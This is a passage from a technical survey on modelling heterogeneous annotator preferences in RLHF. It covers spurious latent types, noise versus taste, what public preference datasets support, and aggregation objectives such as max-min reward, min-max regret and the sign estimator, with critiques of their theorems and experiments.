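The slow case carries over to preference data, but the fast case mostly doesn't. Unequal shares help in Luo and Hashemi's model because its two types must be exact opposites, so the weighted average of the two vectors isn't zero and the mistake shows up in the average answers. Ordinary latent types have separate rewards, so two spurious types can differ while their average still matches every pooled frequency, whatever the shares.

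The growth factor from the section on EM confirms that EM can fit distinct types where none exist. If everyone picks the first response with probability 0.7, the covariance matrix is 0.84 times the identity. Each step then multiplies a small difference between the fitted types by $0.84/0.84=1$, so to first order the difference doesn't shrink. By a rough calculation, fitting 600 such annotators with six answers each would typically yield two types of equal size whose probabilities of picking the first response differ by about 15 percentage points on each pair, from sampling noise alone. Halving that gap takes about 16 times as many annotators. Testing on held-out annotators would show that these types are spurious, because their answers wouldn't repeat the same noise.

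This covers fitting two types when only one exists. Luo and Hashemi describe the case with more components as an open problem. That case is the usual one in practice, for instance when three types are fitted but only two exist.

### Same taste, different noise

In a variant of the running example, all annotators share one reward and prefer the first response on every pair. Half of them are careful and pick it with probability 0.9, while the other half click at random. The pooled frequency is still 0.7 on every pair, and the largest eigenvalue is still 1.64. Two types beat one by 0.203 per held-out annotator, against 0.205 in the original. The first two checks therefore support two types almost as strongly as before, even though all the annotators have the same preferences.

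The pattern across pairs distinguishes the two cases. If annotators differ only in noise, plotting one type's log-odds against the other's, with a point for each pair, gives points on a line through the origin. The original example's points, at $(2.2,0)$ and $(0,2.2)$, do not lie on such a line. When the estimates are noisy, it is better to fit the restricted model directly, with one shared reward and a multiplier for each group, and compare its held-out linked score with that of a model with separate rewards.

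Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model noise differences directly. An annotator with traits $x$, such as age or familiarity with chatbots, chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(s_\gamma(x)\,[r_\theta(a)-r_\theta(b)]\big),\qquad s_\gamma(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma\cdot\psi(x).$$

The reward $r_\theta$ is linear in known features and the same for everyone. The term $\psi_0$ has no free coefficient, which fixes the scale that comparisons alone do not determine. The algorithm alternates gradient steps on $\theta$ and $\gamma$. Its squared error falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, if the starting values are close enough to the true ones and $\theta$ and $\gamma$ interact only weakly.

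On PRISM, the estimated multiplier varied with several traits. It was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers. The confidence intervals, about ±0.006 for people aged 55 to 64, are probably too narrow. Their calculation assumes that the 42,306 comparisons are independent, but each annotator supplied about 28 of them.

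A bigger problem with reading these numbers as reliability is that a model with one shared reward can represent differences in taste only as noise. Suppose type 1 dominates the running example and sets the shared reward. Type 2's members then choose at random on the only pairs where that reward differs, so the best multiplier for them is zero and they would look like people who weren't paying attention.

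Choices alone may not show whether annotators differ in taste or in reliability. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that one annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. In the running example, then, everyone could want both accuracy and politeness, but half the annotators can't judge accuracy and the other half can't judge tone. This would produce the same outcome vectors as the two tastes, so comparing likelihoods can't distinguish the two explanations, however many answers are collected. Letting annotators abstain or asking for their reasons might help.

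### What the public datasets can support

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses to each on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. The table compares PRISM with three other datasets. Community Alignment comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, HH is Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, and TL;DR contains comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For TL;DR, the table includes only workers who appear in both the training and test data.

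| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 | 40 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 | about 150,000 |
| Comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 (median) | 67 (median) | about 3,750 (mean) |
| Annotator identifiers | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Prompts shared by several annotators | no | no | 2,582 with at least 10 each | not reported |

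HH has no annotator identifiers, so none of the checks above can run on it.

PRISM links ratings to participants but has no common set of questions. A few prompts recur. For example, Kirk and colleagues found one neighbourhood in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. This overlap falls far short of the shared list of pairs that the tensor and net-win methods need, so neither can be used on PRISM. Methods that score responses by their features can still run.

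Two features of PRISM need care even then. First, annotators choose their own topics, so what they see depends to some extent on who they are. Of the estimated links between identity and topic, 11% were significant at a level where chance would give 1%. Second, splitting each set of four rated responses into six comparisons and treating them as six linked answers is a mistake, because the comparisons share noise. For three equally good responses under Plackett-Luce, the answers to "$a$ or $b$?" and "$a$ or $c$?" have a covariance of 0.33 even if all annotators are identical, twice the covariance that the types produce in the running example. Treating each set as one ranking or using one pair per prompt avoids this.

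Some evidence suggests that PRISM's recoverable differences are small. In *PRISM-X*, returning participants compared a model tuned to their own earlier ratings with one tuned on everyone's. They chose the personal model's opening response as the best in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, and rated the personal one 1.5 points higher out of 100. The pooled model could have learned some of the differences between participants from their prompts, since different people ask different things.

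Community Alignment is the most promising of the four. Each choice is among four responses, which makes opposed types easier to detect, and many people answered the same prompts. But the tensor method needs people who answered the same *combinations* of prompts. Only opening prompts can be shared, and the median annotator had 26 conversations. Even if each conversation began with one of the 2,582 shared prompts, chosen at random, an average of 0.35 annotators would have answered any given pair of these prompts, and 0.003 any given three, while the running example needs hundreds. If the prompts were handed out in batches, overlap within a batch would be much denser, so the first step is to count the annotators for each combination.

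The totals look better for methods based on features. Kong and colleagues' rate for finding the reward subspace gives about 16,000 answers for two types and 4,096 features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. PRISM and Community Alignment both have more answers than that, although the theorem doesn't cover binary choices.

TL;DR, by contrast, has few workers but so many answers from each that one could fit a reward model per person and skip types. With only 40 people, the estimated share of a type that makes up half the population has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and a 5% minority would have two members. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* split 21 of these workers into two groups and trained a reward model on each. The two models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, against 52.1% for a single model. The single model was barely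 better than chance, so it had learned very little. Splitting the workers at random would have shown how much of the gain was due to types.

Synthetic data can supply volume but not this kind of evidence. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference examples. A language model wrote each scenario separately for each respondent, and wrote the response that person would supposedly prefer. The respondents therefore share no questions, and the choices contain no human noise. A classifier given the differences between preferred and rejected responses identified the respondent's country among five with 78% accuracy. This is an encouraging sign that values survived the conversion, but the model that wrote the responses was given each person's demographic profile, so some of the signal may come from there.

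## From estimated types to a single policy

A developer who has estimated the types can train one policy for each and give every user the policy for their type. This works only if the developer can identify each user's type. Otherwise, one policy has to serve everybody, and the developer must decide what it should maximize.

### What a single reward model costs a minority

The simplest choice is to ignore the types and train on one pooled reward. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the harm this does to a distinctive type. Score any policy by type $u$'s expected reward minus the usual divergence penalty. The alignment gap is the score of the type's own best policy minus the score of the pooled one, and the theorem gives

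$$\text{gap}_u\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-q_u)}{D^2}.$$

Here $D$ bounds the length of the feature vectors, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and $L$ is a constant from the penalized objective. With two types, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their choice distributions. On pair 1 of the running example, the types pick the first response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, so $\epsilon$ is 0.4. The pooled probability of 0.7 differs from each type's probability by 0.2, which is $\epsilon(1-q_u)$. A smaller type has less weight in the pooled probability, so its error is larger.

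The theorem assumes unlimited data, exact optimization and rewards that are linear in known features. It also assumes that one reward reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly, which is generally false for a mixture. With more than two types, the result covers only a type that differs the most from some reference type. In the proof sketch, the gap is proportional to the square of the reward error. This suggests that $\epsilon(1-q_u)$ should be squared too, which would make the bound smaller.

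These details matter less than the benchmark, which is each type's own policy. No shared policy can match it for every type. Take $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives the running example's seven responses equal probability. Pooled training leaves gaps to the benchmark of 0.45 for type 1 and 0.34 for type 2. Training on the true average reward, which requires knowing the types, leaves gaps of 0.23 and 0.50. The average gap falls only from 0.40 to 0.36, the lowest any single policy can achieve. Most of the harm in this example therefore comes from sharing a policy, and recovering the types would not remove it.

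### Max-min reward and min-max regret

Chakraborty and colleagues train the shared policy for whichever type currently gets the least reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_k\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Chidambaram and colleagues instead limit the largest regret. Writing $\pi_k^*$ for type $k$'s own policy, they set $R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]$ and solve

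$$\min_\pi\;\max_k\;[R_k(\pi)]^+ +\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values by zero. Regret can be negative because $\pi_k^*$ also pays the divergence penalty, so a policy further from the reference can earn more reward.

The seven responses of the running example don't separate these objectives, because $y_1$ is the best or joint best for both types. Suppose a new prompt has two possible responses. X is two steps more accurate than Y, and Y is one step more polite. Type 1 then prefers X by 4.39 and type 2 prefers Y by 2.20. Without the divergence penalty, the objectives lead to these policies:

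| Objective | Rewards of X set to zero | Rewards of Y set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min reward | Always X | Always Y |
| Min-max regret | X two-thirds of the time | X two-thirds of the time |
| Average reward | Always X | Always X |

Both columns describe the same people and predict the same answers to every comparison. But the max-min policy reverses because, unlike the other two policies, it depends on the arbitrary constant in each type's rewards. Both types have a regret of 1.46 at the min-max solution.

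Shirali and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a rule combines the types' rewards for a response into one number, and it must rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. Under weak conditions, the rule must be a weighted sum plus a constant, which excludes max-min. The theorem does not cover regret, because a response's regret also depends on the rewards of other responses.

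Even with the zero point removed, the scale of each type's rewards is still undetermined. If type 2's members answer half as consistently as type 1's, a measured difference of 2.20 represents a true difference of 4.39 in type 1's units. The min-max regret policy then chooses X half the time, and the options tie on average reward. Both objectives therefore rely on everyone's answers being equally noisy. Rescaling each type's rewards to the same variance isn't neutral either. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that normalizing rewards that differ in scale can silently change how much each part of the data counts.

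### How estimation errors reach the policy

For a single type, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_k(y)/\beta}$. If training uses an estimate $\hat r_k$, the type loses exactly $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_k^*)$. When the errors are small compared with $\beta$, this is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_k^*}\big[\hat r_k(y)-r_k(y)\big].$$

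Halving the errors therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, and an error that is the same for every response causes no loss. With $\beta=1$, type 1 loses 0.45 under the pooled policy but 0.03 under a policy trained on the rewards from the spectral grouping described earlier, which misplaced 14.1% of annotators. So rough estimates of the types can be good enough when each type gets its own policy.

The effect of errors on a shared policy depends on the objective. The average reward is not very sensitive to them. The 60/40 population, which can't be distinguished from the true one using two linked answers, has average reward steps of 1.03 for accuracy and 1.23 for tone, compared with the true value of 1.10 for both. Max-min reward and min-max regret don't depend on the types' shares, so a spurious type fitted to noise can determine the policy as easily as a type that makes up half the population.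 Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that EM-DPO has found the types correctly.

A small regret is also a weaker result than accurate rewards. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of feasible policies does not generally transfer to another, whereas an accurate utility vector can be reused. A developer who later changes the base model would therefore need accurate rewards.

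### The price of finding the worst-off group

*SharedRep-RLHF* gives a bound on the data that the max-min objective needs. The algorithm fits the shared features and each group's weights on them by maximum likelihood, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and finds the max-min policy. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best max-min value with high probability, it suffices for the number of answers to exceed the larger of two terms:

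- The first grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for ordinary RLHF.
- The second doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. It pays for identifying the worst-off group and grows roughly as $1/\Delta^4$.

The gap $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in entropy between the worst-off group's ideal policy and any other group's. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over responses. If $\Delta$ is a tenth of its largest possible value, the second term contains a factor of about 66 million.

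The theorem assumes that every annotator's group is known. A footnote suggests using the clustering algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues when groups are unknown, but the bound doesn't account for clustering errors, so the guarantee doesn't cover latent types.

Even with labels, the theorem has problems. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves its ideal policy, and hence $\Delta$, unchanged, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. The proof doesn't account for this because it drops a normalizing term that differs between groups. It also relies on a lemma in which each group's reward error shrinks as the total number of answers grows. The lemma can't hold for every group, because it would give the same accuracy for a group that had supplied no answers, even though that group's weights could be anything.

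The second term also looks avoidable. The minimum of several numbers changes by no more than the largest change in any of them. So if the estimated rewards are accurate for every group, the max-min policy is nearly optimal even if the algorithm misidentifies the worst-off group, since confusing two groups that are almost equally badly off does little harm.

### Win rates of MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues compared their max-min policy with single-reward policies trained on increasingly unequal mixtures of two simulated groups. GPT-4 used each group's preferences to judge how often each policy's answers to 50 prompts beat those of the original Tulu2-7B model. Group A is the majority in the unequal mixtures, and P1 to P3 are three pairs of opposing preferences.

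| Win rate (%) | P1, A | P1, B | P2, A | P2, B | P3, A | P3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

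At 10:1, single-reward training leaves the minority worse off than no training, while the majority does about as well as before. Max-min's advantage over these rows is harder to interpret because the max-min policy appears to have been trained only on equal groups. It beats the single-reward policy trained at 1:1 by an average of 1.4 points for group A and 4.3 for group B. If each figure comes from 50 comparisons, its standard error is about 7 points, so the evidence for a benefit with equal groups is weak.

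Max-min training can't protect a group whose reward is estimated badly. *SharedRep-RLHF* tests it on groups of unequal size, with known group labels. On film reviews, where the minority wants text that is positive as well as concise, the minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.67 at a 20% share to 0.59 at 1%. The shared-feature method scored 0.73 and 0.69 at those shares, and a max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81. On school mathematics problems, sharing features helped at minority shares up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%.

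### Maximum regrets of EM-DPO's aggregation

Chidambaram and colleagues describe two practical ways to minimize the largest regret. One keeps the type policies fixed and only chooses how often to use each. This is a zero-sum game in which one player picks the mixing weights and the other picks the type with the most regret. A standard algorithm solves it with an error of order $\log K\,\log T/T$ after $T$ steps. This guarantee applies only to the game with the given policies and does not show that those policies represent real types.

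Their experiments use the other method, an approximation that needs less computation but has no such guarantee. It trains a new policy by weighted DPO, measures each type's regret, and increases the weight of annotators who probably belong to the types with the most regret. The table gives the largest regret of any type.

| Largest regret | Opinion questions | Simulated personalities |
|---|---|---|
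| Min-max regret aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Uniform mixing of the type policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The aggregated policy did best on both datasets. On the personalities dataset, however, it reduced the largest regret of any type by only 17% relative to ordinary DPO, and it raised another type's regret from 1.46 to 1.74. Mixing the type policies uniformly did worse than ordinary DPO, which doesn't estimate types at all.

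These regrets may be poor measures of the real groups' regret. The method measures reward with the type policies, so an error in a type affects both the training target and the score. On the personality data, the results list four types, although the simulation contained three personalities. A test of fairness would compute regret from the true personalities' rewards, which were available.

### Learning the average without the types

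Maximising average reward may not require recovering the types, but ordinary DPO does not rank responses by that average. Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, it ranks them by Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. In one of their examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favours medium ones. The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. In 1,519 survey questions, changing the sampling could alter the ranking in 20% of cases.

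*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) offers a simple alternative for anonymous comparisons. It shows that when features are Gaussian, the pooled fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's reward vectors, with less weight for people whose choices are more consistent, so strong preferences count for too little. Its estimator chooses the reward that agrees with as many answers as possible, which means fitting only which option the majority prefers in each comparison, not how large that majority is.

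It works if rewards are symmetric around their average, so that every deviation is as common as its opposite. Then most people choose the response with the higher average reward. Two equally common types always satisfy this assumption. In the example with X and Y, X's average reward is higher by 1.10, and annotators choose X 54% of the time.

Two different types with unequal shares never satisfy it, and the estimator can then fail on the problem that motivates it. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option, by a reward difference of 1, and the rest strongly prefer the other. If the minority's reward difference is 4, the average reward favours the minority's option by 0.5, but 52% of answers favour the majority's option. The pooled fit and the sign estimator both wrongly favour the majority's option.

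For linear rewards, the angle between the estimated and true average reward vectors shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of answers, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$. The proof requires feature differences to vary continuously around zero, which is not true of text. Exact minimization is computationally hard in general, so the implementation uses a smooth approximation to the sign function.

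In simulations with 200 synthetic personas, which need not be symmetric, the estimator reduced the angle from 63° to 41° and disagreement with the true average from about 12% to 8%. It also beat the hard-assignment algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF with two, three and five types, but that algorithm was a weak competitor because each simulated user gave only five answers about responses with 2,880 features. A 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human-feedback datasets, where the method predicted preferences better than standard training and several approaches that model user groups.

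The estimator gives up everything except the direction of the average. It can't personalize, measure anyone's regret, or show that a minority exists.

### Groups that the product can see

Some products have relevant information about their users, such as their custom instructions. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use such information in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* to choose between responses to a fixed prompt, with one comparison per user. Their algorithm learns a policy that depends on group membership, and groups may overlap. It guarantees for every group at once that members would not, on average, much prefer any fixed distribution over responses to the policy. The required number of comparisons grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users.

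If no one's rewards differ by more than $c$, the best average reward a group could get from a fixed distribution is, with enough data, at most

$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{e^c+1}{e^c-1}$$

times what it actually gets. For $c=2.2$ this is 1.37. The ratio again needs a zero point and a common scale, which the model supplies by giving everyone utilities between 0 and 1. In a test on ratings of four coffees, the worst group's ratio was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. The approach avoids estimating types, but it can't protect a type that cuts across the visible groups, and it needs the same group information whenever someone uses the product.

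### Direct training on several people's answers

With two linked answers per annotator, Shirali and colleagues can make the approximate improvement on DPO mentioned earlier. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average reward difference on a pair and $V$ its variance across types. Then

$$\Pr(a\succ b)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V .$$

DPO omits the second term, so on pair 1 of the running example it converts the pooled probability of 0.7 to a reward difference of 0.85. The corrected formula gives 1.13, close to the true 1.10. Estimating $V$ requires the probability that one person would give the same answer twice to the same question. Unless the data include people answering the same question more than once, a model has to extrapolate this probability from answers to different questions.

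If instead one person of each type answers every question, direct training can be made consistent by keeping only the unanimous answers. On pair 1, both types choose the first response with probability $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ and both choose the second with probability $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. The odds are 9 to 1, or $e^{2\times1.10}$, so half the log-odds is exactly the average.

Discarding disagreements can remove most of the data. With two types, half the questions about pair 1 end in disagreement. If there were ten types, five that care about accuracy and five about tone, fewer than 2% of the questions would get unanimous answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the text only through the policy and the reference model must ignore every disagreement.

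In their experiment with three simulated types, training on unanimous answers raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% and the DPO policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulation kept asking all three types about each pair until they agreed, so it used many more answers than the final number of labels suggests.

The recommended alternative is to learn a separate reward for each type, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This uses the disagreements and remains consistent, but it requires knowing or first recovering the types, then training and storing a reward model for each one.
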